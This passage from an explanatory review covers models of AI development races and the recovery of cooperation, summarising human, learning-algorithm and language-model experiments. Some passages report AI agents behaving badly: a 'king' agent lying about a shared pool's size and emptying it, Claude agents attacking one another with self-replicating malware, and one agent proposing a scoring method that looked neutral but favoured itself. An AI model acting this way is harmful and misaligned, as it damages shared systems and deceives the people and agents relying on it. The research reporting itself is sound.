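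The rival can also make promises easier to believe. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that partly contains a rising one without going to war. Partial containment reduces what a hostile rising state can gain by pretending to be friendly, so cooperative behaviour becomes better evidence of good intentions. A model that lets the weaker side choose only between trust and war omits this option.

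### A race between people

Experiments can test whether people respond to the risks and rivals in a race as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to run imaginary companies that raced in pairs, and analysed the choices of 338 participants. In each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. They could see each other's past choices and progress.

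Unsafe development also paid more in each round:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth on, for an average of nine. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100, and tied players shared it. But a winner or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%.

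In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe get 59 each. A single Unsafe choice against a rival who always chooses Safe wins the whole prize and raises the expected payoff to about 103 at the 60% cap and 99 at the 90% cap. If both players always choose Unsafe, each can expect only 27 at the 60% cap and 7 at the 90% cap. At the 10% cap, each can expect 61 if both always choose Unsafe, slightly more than if both always choose Safe, so that version is hardly a dilemma.

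Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%. They found no significant difference, and people's general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. The results they emphasise come from later, exploratory analysis. A rival's Unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose Unsafe in the next round, at least if the race was level and the player had just chosen Safe. Players who began with Unsafe tended to choose it more often later.

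Players who were behind also took more risks than those who were ahead. This resembles the pacing strategy in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, in which the follower races to catch up while the leader slows down. The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect of being ahead after both players had chosen Safe was just significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Players' earlier choices also affected who was ahead, so the correlation doesn't show that position caused the behaviour.

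The insensitivity to the cap is a more serious problem for the theory. Fernández Domingos and Han compared their results with a model in which players copy successful strategies. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), the model's main setting predicts Unsafe choices 99.2% of the time at the 10% cap, 98.0% at 60% and 1.9% at 90%. People showed nothing like the predicted fall between 60% and 90%. The model fitted their choices best when its players copied success much less reliably and tried other strategies more often.

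The experiment leaves out two main features of the race between firms. In the race, a disaster ends both firms' profits, but in the experiment a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. Players also saw each other's choices after every round, so nobody could build a secret lead. An experiment on hidden jumps could keep the same payoffs but reveal each choice several rounds late.

### The same race between language models

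Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player race and compared the models' first five rounds with those of 340 people. They collected 60 sequences of play from each model.

| Player | Unsafe choices in rounds 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

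The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. A modeller who replaced people with one of these systems could therefore get a mostly safe or mostly unsafe race with the same payoffs, depending on which system they chose.

A model can match the human average and still be a poor substitute for people. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of play into eleven common patterns, and people produced all eleven. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but 52% of its sequences fitted none of the patterns. Every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fitted one of two patterns, both of which began with mutual safety.

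The best predictor of a player's next move was the rival's last move for people and Claude Sonnet 5, the gap in progress for GPT-5-nano, and the cap on risk for two Gemini models. A jump that put one player far ahead might therefore change GPT-5-nano's behaviour directly, but change Claude Sonnet 5's mainly through how the rival then played.

Adding players made the effect of position less predictable. In races of three to five companies, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33% when last, as would be expected if fear of falling behind encourages risk-taking. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, leaders chose Unsafe more often (63%) than companies in last place (50%). GPT-5.4-nano, without that description, chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in any position.

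Some of this behaviour may come from misunderstanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model outside the main group, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules and the arithmetic. It recalled the rules 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs 17% of the time. The test doesn't show how well the seven other models understood the race. In a separate comparison, giving players a card with the immediate consequences of each choice changed the share of Unsafe choices from 52% to 61%, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. A model that can't keep track of who is ahead may fail to respond to a capability jump for reasons unrelated to its willingness to cooperate, so the modeller should check for this before running the race.

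## Testing whether adaptive populations return to cooperation

The equilibrium tests assume that everyone else is cooperating, but after a disruption many players may have stopped, so an agreement can pass the tests and still collapse. To find out whether cooperation would return, modellers simulate a population whose members change strategy over time and see where it ends up from different starting points.

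### How strategies spread

The standard model is replicator dynamics. Members of a large population meet in random pairs and play the repeated game, and strategies with above-average payoffs become more common. Nobody has to calculate an equilibrium. Strategies could spread because people copy successful neighbours, or because badly run firms go bankrupt.

Let x be the share of players who follow grim trigger, while the rest always defect. Then

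rate of change of x = x(1 − x)(G − D),

where G and D are the average payoffs of the two strategies. Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, work through the case where each pair meets only once, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Defectors always earn more, so they take over from any mixed start.

Repetition gives cooperators a chance. At δ = 0.8, the average payoffs per round are:

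| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player uses grim trigger | 3 | 0.8 |
| Player always defects | 1.8 | 1 |

Grim trigger earns 1.2 more than defecting does against a conditional cooperator, and 0.2 less against a defector. If x is the share of conditional cooperators in the population, grim trigger spreads when 1.2x exceeds 0.2(1 − x), which happens when x is above 1/7, or about 14%. Below that share it dies out.

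If a capability jump raises everyone's T from 5 to 9, defecting against a grim-trigger player earns 2.6. Grim trigger's advantage then shrinks from 1.2 to 0.4, and the share of grim-trigger players needed for cooperation to recover rises to about 33%. A population with a 25% share therefore recovers before the jump but collapses after it. Cooperation is an equilibrium in both cases, since the critical discount factor rises only to 0.75.

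The general threshold is

x* = (1 − δ)(P − S) / [R − (1 − δ)T − δP + (1 − δ)(P − S)].

Experimental economists use the same number to describe a single player's beliefs. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Vespa, Weidman and Wilson, 2021) defines it as how likely a player must think the other is to cooperate conditionally before doing the same is worthwhile.

The collapse is slow enough that a short simulation could easily miss it. One unit of time here is the time in which a rare strategy that earns 1 point per round more than the average grows by a factor of about 2.7. Before the jump, grim trigger grows from 25% to 90% of the population in about seven units. After the jump, it takes about twelve units to fall from 25% to 10%, and its share drops by less than one percentage point in the first unit.

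If only one side gains from the jump, the modeller needs two populations, one strong and one weak, whose members meet each other. Cooperation then spreads among the strong if more than 33% of the weak cooperate, and among the weak if more than 14% of the strong do. If both populations start with the same share of cooperators, cooperation recovers when that share is above about 21%, so a start at 25% no longer fails. Cooperation grows fast enough among the weak to pass 33%, and it then spreads among the strong too. In this model, recovery is harder after a shared jump than after a one-sided one, even though both raise the critical discount factor to 0.75.

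### Local stability and basin size

A state is locally stable if a population returns to it after a small disturbance. Full cooperation is locally stable both before and after the jump, because a few defectors among many conditional cooperators earn less than the cooperators do. Local stability covers only small disturbances, as *Multi-node basin stability in complex dynamical networks* (2016) points out. In 2013 Menck, Heitzig and colleagues proposed a complementary measure, basin stability. *Basin stability and limit cycles in a conceptual model for climate tipping* (2020) defines it as the probability that a system returns to a given state after a disturbance, which may be large.

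The next table compares the two measures at δ = 0.8 when a payoff changes for everyone. The third column gives the rate at which a small group of defectors shrinks.

| Payoff change | Critical discount factor | Decline of a few defectors | Share of conditional cooperators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.2 | 14% |
| T from 5 to 9 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 33% |
| P from 1 to 2 | 0.67 | 0.4 | 50% |
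| S from 0 to −15 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 73% |

The rise in P is milder than the rise in T by the equilibrium test and equal to it by the local test, but it leaves cooperation with a smaller basin of attraction. The fall in S doesn't change the result of either test, but after it, cooperation can spread only if nearly three quarters of the population already cooperate conditionally. A modeller who checks only the critical discount factor would therefore get the order of severity mostly wrong.

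To estimate basin stability in a larger model, the modeller draws many random starting points and calculates the fraction that lead back to cooperation. In the running example, basin stability is 86% before the rise in T and 67% after it if every starting share is equally likely. With 1,000 draws, the standard error is about 1 to 1.5 percentage points.

The result depends on which disturbances the modeller considers likely. Basin stability falls from 86% to 22% after the jump if disturbances always leave between 10% and 40% of players cooperating conditionally, but stays at 100% if they always leave at least half. The modeller should therefore state the range of disturbances along with the result. *Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems* (van Kan, Jegminat and colleagues, 2016) extends the measure to account for how long the return takes, which matters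 if an agreement has to recover before the next jump.

*Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) shows that cooperation can pass the equilibrium test even when its basin of attraction is small. The paper models two households that want to run appliances at the same time of day but would both save money by taking turns. Turn-taking can be an equilibrium if the inconvenience of moving, set at 0.5, is less than the discount factor δ. The paper reports two-population replicator dynamics from 1,000 random starts at δ = 0.51 and δ = 0.95. Both values pass the test, but at 0.51 most runs ended with neither household ever moving. Many more runs reached turn-taking at 0.95.

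### Four ways to lose cooperation

The ramp control described earlier separates two ways a system can lose a stable state. The state can disappear, or conditions can change too fast for the system to follow. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) also includes random noise, which can push a system out of a state that is still stable. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) adds a single large disturbance. The table applies all four mechanisms to a rise in T at δ = 0.8.

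| Cause of the loss | Can a step trigger it? | Can a ramp trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation stops being stable | Yes, if T ends above 11 | Yes, when T passes 11 |
| Noise | Indirectly, by raising the threshold | Indirectly, by raising it gradually |
| One large disturbance | Yes, if it scares players into defecting | Less likely |
| Change faster than adaptation | Yes | Only if the ramp is short |

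The critical discount factor reaches 0.8 at T = 11. Above that value of T, even a lone defector among conditional cooperators earns more than they do, so a ramp only postpones the collapse.

Noise comes from players who experiment or make mistakes, and from chance in small populations. To end full cooperation, it has to reduce the share of conditional cooperators by 86 percentage points when T is 5 and by 67 when T is 9. The longer a population stays at the higher T, the more likely such a drop becomes. Payoffs can also be noisy. According to *Unfair and Anomalous Evolutionary Dynamics from Fluctuating Payoffs* (2018), a prisoner's dilemma with fluctuating payoffs can evolve like a game in which cooperators and defectors coexist, so replacing the payoffs with their averages may give the wrong answer.

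A rise in T does not immediately change anyone's strategy, but news of a jump might frighten people into defecting. If 70% of a fully cooperative population switched to defection overnight, the remaining 30% would rebuild cooperation at T = 5 but dwindle at T = 9. A sudden jump is dangerous in this model because it can cause such a scare while also shrinking the basin.

The speed of change matters for a population that is still recovering from an earlier setback. Three runs again start with 25% conditional cooperators, and all end with the same payoffs. If T jumps to 9 at once, the conditional cooperators die out. If T rises steadily to 9 over four units of time, they reach about 32.5%, just short of the final threshold, and die out more slowly. If the rise takes five units, they reach 36% and cooperation recovers.

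However, a single step halfway through the five-unit ramp would have done no harm either, because at T = 5 the population needs only two units to grow from 25% to 33%. The ramp helps by giving cooperation time to recover, and its smoothness adds almost nothing. A modeller who compared the ramp only with an immediate step would miss this.

Strictly speaking, rate-induced tipping begins from a stable state that moves as conditions change. Under a simple rule from Ashwin and colleagues, if the stable state moves at speed r and the system closes a fraction m of the gap per unit of time, the system lags behind by r/m and tips if this lag takes it beyond the edge of the basin. For example, if the stable level of cooperation falls by 2 percentage points per round and the population closes 10% of the gap per round, the population lags by 20 points, so it tips if the edge is 15 points away. The rule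 can overestimate the speed needed to cause tipping, because the pull back to the stable state usually weakens with distance. In one of their examples, the estimate is four times too high.

In the model with two strategies, the stable states are always full cooperation and full defection, so they do not move as T rises from 5 to 9. A population in which everyone already uses grim trigger therefore keeps cooperating, however fast T rises. *Parameter shifts for nonautonomous systems in low dimension* (2015) proves more generally that some systems can't undergo irreversible rate-induced tipping. Testing for this tipping requires a game in which the stable mix of strategies changes with capability.

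Leaving out other strategies also makes full cooperation look safer than it is. Hilbe (2018) explains that when everybody reciprocates, unconditional cooperators do just as well, so their number can grow by chance until defectors can exploit them. In the running example, a population of cooperators can repel the first defectors if at least 63% of its members would punish a defection when T = 5, or at least 94% when T = 9. A population in which 80% would punish looks fully cooperative before and after the jump, but defectors can begin to spread only after it. A simulation should therefore record how many players would punish a defection, as well as how many cooperate.

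### Why reversing the jump may not help

Hysteresis means that undoing a change does not undo its effect. Suppose T rises to 12 and cooperation almost vanishes. If regulators then bring T back to 5, the old payoffs return, but the share of conditional cooperators is still below 14% and keeps falling. Full defection is stable at every T in this example, so no reduction in T can restore cooperation without outside intervention.

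When T rises to 9 with conditional cooperators at 25%, they take almost nine units of time to fall to 14%. If T returns to 5 before then, they still recover. Hastings and colleagues describe the same opportunity for coral reefs, where quick action can save a reef that has passed its tipping point but is changing slowly.

Some games allow recovery, but only after conditions become much more favourable to cooperation than they were at the collapse. Weitz and colleagues give an example in which payoffs depend on the state of a shared resource, n, from 0 (depleted) to 1 (plentiful). Defection becomes more attractive as the resource becomes more plentiful. Below n = 0.5 cooperation always takes over, above 0.75 defection does, and in between either can persist. If n rises slowly past 0.75, cooperation collapses and does not start to recover until n falls below 0.5. At n = 0.6, the population would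 still be defecting, although one that had never gone past 0.75 would still be cooperating.

To detect hysteresis, the modeller runs the capability path forwards and then backwards, pausing long enough at each level for the population to settle. If the share of cooperators at the same capability level differs between the two passes, cooperation depends on the population's history.

Players who never change strategy can provide the outside push back to cooperation. Han and colleagues report that in existing models a small share of artificial agents that always cooperate can stabilise cooperation, though the benefit depends on how strongly the others respond to payoffs. In the running example, agents that always follow grim trigger guarantee recovery if they make up more than 14% of the population at T = 5. At T = 9 they must make up more than 33%, so a group of these agents that was large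 enough before a jump could be too small after it.

### When behaviour changes the game

So far, T has risen regardless of what the players did. *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Hilbe, Šimsa and colleagues, 2018) studies a two-state game of the kind described earlier, in which players get the richer game next round only if both have just cooperated. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2 in the richer game or 1.2 in the poorer one. In simulations where players imitated successful strategies, populations adapted towards full cooperation, but cooperation stayed low when players always faced the richer game or always faced the poorer one.

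Their explanation centres on a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players did the same thing in the previous round and defects otherwise. Suppose both players use it and one defects once. The cheater gets 2, then both defect and get 0, then both cooperate in the poorer game and get 0.2, and after that everything is back to normal. The total over three rounds is 2.2, compared with 3 for cooperating throughout. If the game were always the richer one, the third round would bring 1 instead of 0.2 and cheating would also total 3, so the strategy would only just deter it. With benefits b₁ and b₂ and cost c, the condition is

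2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c.

Hilbe and colleagues tested all eight simple rules for moving between the two games. Players spent more time in the richer game under six of them but cooperated under only two. Both of those rules move players to the richer game after mutual cooperation and to the poorer one after mutual defection. A valuable capability might therefore lead players to cooperate if they can keep it only by cooperating, but it would not if it arrives whatever they do.

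Defection should also have quick consequences. In a four-player version, contributions to a common fund were multiplied by up to 1.6, and this multiplier fell when players defected. Players cooperated 90% of the time when a single defection immediately removed the whole gain, 77% when the gain shrank gradually with the number of defectors, and 68% when the loss was delayed. When the multiplier stayed high regardless of defections, they cooperated 15% of the time.

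Players may not know which game they are in, for example because a rival hides its capability. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* finds no general rule for whether this reduces cooperation. In some two-state games, cooperation evolves only if players have precise information about the state, while in others it is most common when they have no information about it.

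In the full model by Weitz and colleagues, cooperators restore a shared resource and defectors deplete it. Defection earns more when the resource is plentiful, under the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, but cooperation earns more when the resource is depleted. If cooperators restore the resource twice as fast as defectors degrade it, cooperation and the resource rise and fall in a permanent cycle, with cooperators averaging one third of the population. A single observation could suggest that cooperation had recovered or collapsed, depending on its timing, so the useful measure is average cooperation over several cycles.

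Other payoffs can make the swings grow or die away. They die away if the reward for cooperating among defectors is large enough when the resource is depleted, so that someone gains by starting the repair alone. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in the plentiful state, the reward for being the only cooperator in the depleted state must be more than half the reward for cooperating with another cooperator. Hilbe and colleagues add that in games without repeated meetings, this kind of feedback cannot save cooperators if they are worse off than defectors in every state.

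The jump can also come from evolution within the population. *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games* (2014) simulates players whose strategies and payoffs both evolve. Cooperative strategies dominate at first, so changes that make mutual cooperation more valuable spread. These changes also raise the cost of cooperating, and defectors eventually take over even though the reward for mutual cooperation (R) is still rising. A model in which a jump raises R but not the cost of cooperating would miss this path to collapse.

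In *Endogenous Feedback in Coevolutionary Games Reshapes the Stability of Cooperation* (Latora, 2025), payoffs respond immediately to the level of cooperation. Even without a delay, this feedback can stabilise cooperation that would fail in any fixed game, or destabilise cooperation that would otherwise last. The modeller therefore has to decide whether a new capability's payoffs depend on how many players cooperate, even if nothing else in the environment changes.

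### People who moved between groups of two and four

Vespa and colleagues tested whether people stay stuck in old habits when the game changes. Students at the University of Pittsburgh played 20 repeated games, each with a 75% chance of another round, in randomly formed groups. In each round a player received:

| | All others cooperate | Anyone else defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | $20 | $2 |
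| Player defects | $29 | $11 |

The critical discount factor is 0.5 for any group size, but the belief threshold rises with group size because a player in a group of four needs all three others to cooperate. The other player must be at least 33% likely to cooperate conditionally in a two-player game, while each of the other three must be at least 69% likely to in a group of four, since 0.69³ ≈ 0.33.

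In sessions with a constant group size, 50% of players in pairs cooperated in the opening round of the last five games, compared with 3.5% in groups of four. In other sessions the group size changed after the tenth game, without warning. The next table shows how many players cooperated in the opening round.

| Change in group size | Game 10 | Game 11 | Game 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 4 | 53% | 60% | 17% |
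| From 4 to 2 | 18% | 60% | 58% |

When groups grew, cooperation rose slightly and then declined over the following games. When groups shrank, it tripled immediately and stayed high. An experimenter who stopped after game 11 would have concluded that cooperation survives the move to larger groups.

Replicator dynamics predicts the decline, since 53% is below the new threshold of 69%, but not the recovery, since 18% is below the threshold of 33%. These percentages count everyone who cooperated in the opening round, so they only approximate the share of conditional cooperators, but the failed prediction still points to a limit of the model. People can read new rules and change their behaviour immediately, whereas a replicator population can only build on strategies that are already doing well. The identical figure of 60% in game 11 also suggests that the break and the new instructions encouraged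 players to start afresh, and a real capability jump may come without such a signal.

The change came between games, so nobody faced it in the middle of a partnership. Vespa and colleagues considered a surprise change during a game but decided against it, partly because it would have given only one observation and required a lot of explanation. They also cite experiments in which gradual changes had different effects from sudden ones, including Weber's on coordination groups that grew one step at a time. Their results therefore apply best to large, clearly announced changes.

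Communication increased cooperation much more than a return to easier conditions did. Vespa and colleagues let groups of four chat before each of the last ten games. In the final five games, 99% of players cooperated in the opening round and 81% in later rounds, compared with 3.5% and 0.6% without chat. When the chance of another round was only 50%, exactly the critical level, the rates with chat were 30% and 4%. Chat can get a group to cooperate when cooperation is clearly an equilibrium, but it can't substitute for the incentive to cooperate.

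### Learning algorithms

Software agents that learn by trial and error can be worse than people at returning to cooperation. *Q-learning with biased policy rules* (Compte, 2023) studies pairs of Q-learners, the type of algorithm used in the earlier pricing simulations. These agents almost always choose the action with the higher estimated value. After a long spell of defection, an agent that tries cooperation alone gets exploited, which lowers its estimate of cooperation's value further. To escape, both agents must try cooperation in the same round. If each picks a random action 5% of the time, this happens by chance only about once in 1,600 rounds, and one such round may not be enough to restore cooperation.

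Compte calls these spells Q-traps. Random changes in payoffs make them harder to escape, especially if each agent experiences different changes. He also cites a model by Banchio and Mantegazza in which agents update continuously and independently. If conditions ever force these agents into a long period of defection, they never return to cooperation, even after conditions improve, so a temporary capability jump could end their cooperation permanently.

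Agents with a built-in bias towards cooperation sometimes cooperate even when their own estimates favour defection. This hurts them in the short run but makes the traps rarer and shorter. Compte finds that self-interested owners may choose such a bias for their agents. The bias has to be moderate, because an unbiased learner will eventually discover how to exploit an agent that always cooperates.

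Agents that remember the previous round can do better. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* simulates pairs of these agents and tests recovery directly, because it counts their strategies as cooperative only if they restore cooperation after both agents defect and prevent either from being exploited repeatedly. The best predictor of cooperation is an index that adds up the pull of replicator dynamics across each basin of attraction and compares the total towards cooperation with the total towards defection.

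At δ = 0.8, the index is 133 with the original payoffs, 6.4 when T is 9, 1 when P is 2 and 0.07 when S is −15. For human players, the paper tests a critical value of δ / (1 − δ), which is 4 here. For algorithms, the critical value also depends on how fast they learn and how often they experiment. By the human standard, cooperation should emerge easily before the jump, be borderline after the rise in T and be rare after the other two changes. The algorithms' cooperation rates had a correlation of more than 0.8 with those in laboratory experiments. The link between the index and learning has been observed in the simulations but not proved, so the index is best used to choose which jumps to simulate first.

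Agents can also return to cooperation if defection briefly makes the environment less rewarding. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), mutual cooperation leads to a productive state and any defection leads to a degraded one, where cooperation brings a smaller benefit. Agents could learn to cooperate only in the productive state, which works like grim trigger and breaks down when one of them experiments. They could also learn to cooperate in both states, so that one round of mutual cooperation restores the productive state. Starting from defection, they consistently learned to cooperate in both. This requires a discount factor above c / (b₁ − b₂), where c is the cost of cooperating and b₁ and b₂ are the benefits in the productive and degraded states. With a cost of 1 and benefits of 3 and 1, the threshold is 0.5. With the benefits of 2 and 1.2 that Hilbe and colleagues used,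 no discount factor is high enough, because the temporary loss after a defection is smaller than the cost of cooperating.

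## Running the test with language-model agents

Unlike replicator populations and Q-learners, language models can read new rules, negotiate and change strategy immediately, so they might recover from a capability jump that would trap simpler agents, or exploit it sooner. A researcher can also replace one model with a more capable one mid-game and keep everything else the same, which is impossible with human players.

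### When one agent has more power

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested groups in which one agent had more power from the start. In its simulation, SovSim, four copies of one model share a pool of 120 units for up to 12 rounds. Each agent may take up to 30 units per round. Whatever remains then doubles, up to 120, but the pool collapses if less than 12 remains. A full pool therefore refills if the agents take no more than 60 units per round, or 15 per agent.

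Three versions of the game give one agent an advantage. In the first, a boss chooses last, after seeing what the others took. In the second, a king also chooses last and can take everything that is left. In the third, the king can announce a false pool size before the others choose. The table shows the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds, for six of the eleven models.

| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
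|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across all eleven models, this survival rate was 34.5% lower with a boss than with equal agents, 72.7% lower with a king and 87.3% lower with a king who could lie. GPT-4o was the main exception. Gemini-3.1-Flash also preserved the pool in every run with an honest king, and GPT-5 did so in every run with a boss.

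Each rate comes from only five runs. A result of 100% is compatible with a true rate as low as 48%, and a result of 40% with anything from 5% to 85%. Borah also set the models to choose their most likely output every time, so repeated runs could be nearly identical. Llama-3.3-70B's five games with an honest king all ended with the same total payoff, to the nearest point, so more repeats of this kind would add little evidence.

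The payoffs suggest that many of the kings made a mistake. An agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains after everyone has chosen. Suppose the other three take 15 each, which leaves 75. A king who takes 15 earns 20 and can do the same in every later round. A king who takes all 75 earns 25 once and nothing afterwards. The king's critical discount factor is therefore (25 − 20) / 25 = 0.2, so even a selfish king should wait until the last round to empty the pool. The GPT-4o-mini king took 96% of what remained, on average, and the pool never lasted beyond the first round. The four agents earned 42 between them, compared with 953 in the games with a GPT-4o king.

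The models could often solve the problem when Borah posed it as a question. All six models in the table chose a sustainable plan over a large immediate gain at least 92% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini named a sustainable amount in all 50 questions on that subject. A comprehension test before the game therefore can't by itself predict how an agent will use new power. An equilibrium test can also predict that the resource will survive when real agents destroy it in one round.

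### Disturbances during a run

In SovSim, one agent is a boss or king from the first round, so the agents never experience a change. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) changed a group partway through in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Their simulation, GovSim, also uses a shared resource that doubles each month, but agents can talk after each harvest. Four GPT-4o agents ran a fishery, a pasture or a river for three months. A fifth agent then joined, instructed to maximise its own profit and unaware of what the others had agreed.

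With the newcomer, 5 of 15 runs (33%) lasted the full 12 months, compared with 8 of 15 (53%) for ordinary groups of five. Average survival fell from 9.3 months to 6.6. There were only five runs in each of three settings, and the difference in survival rate could easily be chance (p = 0.46). In one of the more successful runs, the newcomer took a large harvest in month 4, then cut back after discussions with the others. The newcomer had a different goal from the others but no greater ability, so the experiment tests whether a group can absorb a selfish member, not a more capable one.

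A test can also disturb a group by damaging its shared resource. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025) had groups of people and groups of GPT-4 agents collect apples from six trees. Apples grew back faster when more of them remained, and a tree disappeared if someone took its last apple. A program that harvested too much took part throughout. One to three times per game, a shock also removed each apple with a probability of 30%, 50% or 70%, but spared trees with only one apple left.

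People coped well even with the worst shocks, and talking to each other helped them only slightly. GPT-4 agents that could not communicate did much worse as the shocks became more severe. Messages helped them through several intermediate scenarios but not the harshest ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to language models, because GPT-4 is several generations old and had to work from a written description of the map. Both groups also played the scenarios in order of difficulty, so the results can't separate the effect of harsher shocks from that of experience.

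A third kind of disturbance changes how the partner behaves. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani switched the partner from one fixed strategy to another mid-game, using payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They report that the best language model adapted in 3.7 rounds and people in 5.4.

This result is unreliable. Only ten people took part, and the paper's introduction concludes the opposite, that models adapted more slowly than people. The text reports more cooperation from people after the switch, but the table shows 62% for people and 67% for the model. The model's average payoff of 4.01 is also too high, because a player who cooperates 67% of the time can average at most 3.66 per round, even against a partner who always cooperates. The design is still useful, but it needs a better measure of success than a return to cooperation.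 If the opponent has switched to permanent defection, a player who goes back to cooperating is adapting badly.

A capability jump can also make an agent faster than its partner. Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata studied reaction times with the same payoffs in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026). Two agents could change their choice every second for a minute, but each change took effect only after a delay. With both GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, mutual cooperation fell at delays of 5 and 10 seconds but partly recovered at 15 and 20, whereas in theory cooperation should keep getting harder as the delay grows.

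Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the recovery to the agents' habit of retaliating and then quickly forgiving. With a long delay, one defection sets off fewer rounds of retaliation. The prompts gave both agents an agreeable personality, which probably encouraged this habit. A one-minute game has room for only about three exchanges with a 20-second delay, and the experiment included ten trials per delay. Both agents always had the same delay, so the experiment does not show what happens when only one of them becomes faster.

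### Do more capable models cooperate less?

Earlier studies had found that models trained to reason step by step cooperate less than other models. *CoopEval* tested this with six models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. Each model was told to maximise its own points. When they played a game only once, all the recent models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first, so reasoning can't fully explain the lower cooperation. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

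The benchmark then added arrangements that make cooperation an equilibrium. The next table gives the average payoff, scaled so that 0% is the payoff if all players defect and 100% is the payoff if all cooperate. The last column shows the result after the better-scoring models have spread through the population by replicator dynamics.

| Arrangement | Equal mix of models | After better-scoring models spread |
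|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| New partners, with their own record visible | 32% | Not calculated |
| New partners, with their earlier partners' records too | 23% | Not calculated |
| A mediator who can play on the agents' behalf | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts with payments between agents | 80% | 100% |

Competition between models therefore reduces cooperation where cheating is rewarded and increases it where cooperation is. Each combination of models had only three repeats, so the averages are more reliable than the results for any one pair. Gemini 3 Flash played both with and without reasoning, and the difference was negligible in repeated games, where it scored 63% with reasoning and 65% without.

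The low scores with changing partners matter for upgrades because an agent that replaces another is a new partner, and a group may respond to its arrival as well as to its ability. The contract results also show that agents can cooperate on unequal terms. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114%, more than it would have if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56%.

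A study of agents doing realistic work gives a more favourable picture of newer models. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work well together when they can treat each other as tools, but have trouble with long-lived peers that have their own goals. In one experiment, three Claude agents were given access to the same software project and contradictory instructions. None of them knew about the others, according to Infobae's *Anthropic detecta que sus agentes de IA se enfrentan entre sí* (2026). The agents often took each other's work for deliberate obstruction and attacked with increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware.

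Some agents worked out that conflicting instructions were the cause and agreed a truce. They apologised, deleted the malware and asked for a human to step in. Groups of Mythos 5, the newest of the three models tested, reached peace in 98% of cases, while Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 tended to end the dispute by force.

The two findings are compatible. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent told to maximise its points has no reason to cooperate. The agents in the software project could talk, inspect what had happened and appeal to a human, and much of the conflict came from a misunderstanding. A more capable model may be better at telling these situations apart. Whether greater capability increases or reduces cooperation would then depend on the incentives, as it did in the benchmark.

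A truce can also favour the stronger side. Infobae reports that some agents held tournaments to decide whose instructions would prevail, and that one Mythos 5 agent proposed a scoring method that looked neutral but suited its own strengths. If only one agent in the group had been that capable, the others might have accepted the method without noticing the bias. The study compared groups of different models, so it doesn't show what would happen in this case.

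### Upgrading one agent midway

None of these experiments makes one agent more capable partway through a run. SovSim and *CoopEval* hold each agent's position fixed, and the studies with disturbances change the resource, a member's goal, a partner's strategy or the delay. A direct test needs to establish cooperation for a period, then upgrade one agent, and include comparison runs that rule out other explanations.

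The test can use the game from the running example. From round 21, player 1 gets 4 instead of 1 when both defect. As explained earlier, this rules out the old even split, but the players still earn more in total if both cooperate (6) than if both defect (5). The game should therefore let the players send each other messages and payments, so they can agree on new terms.

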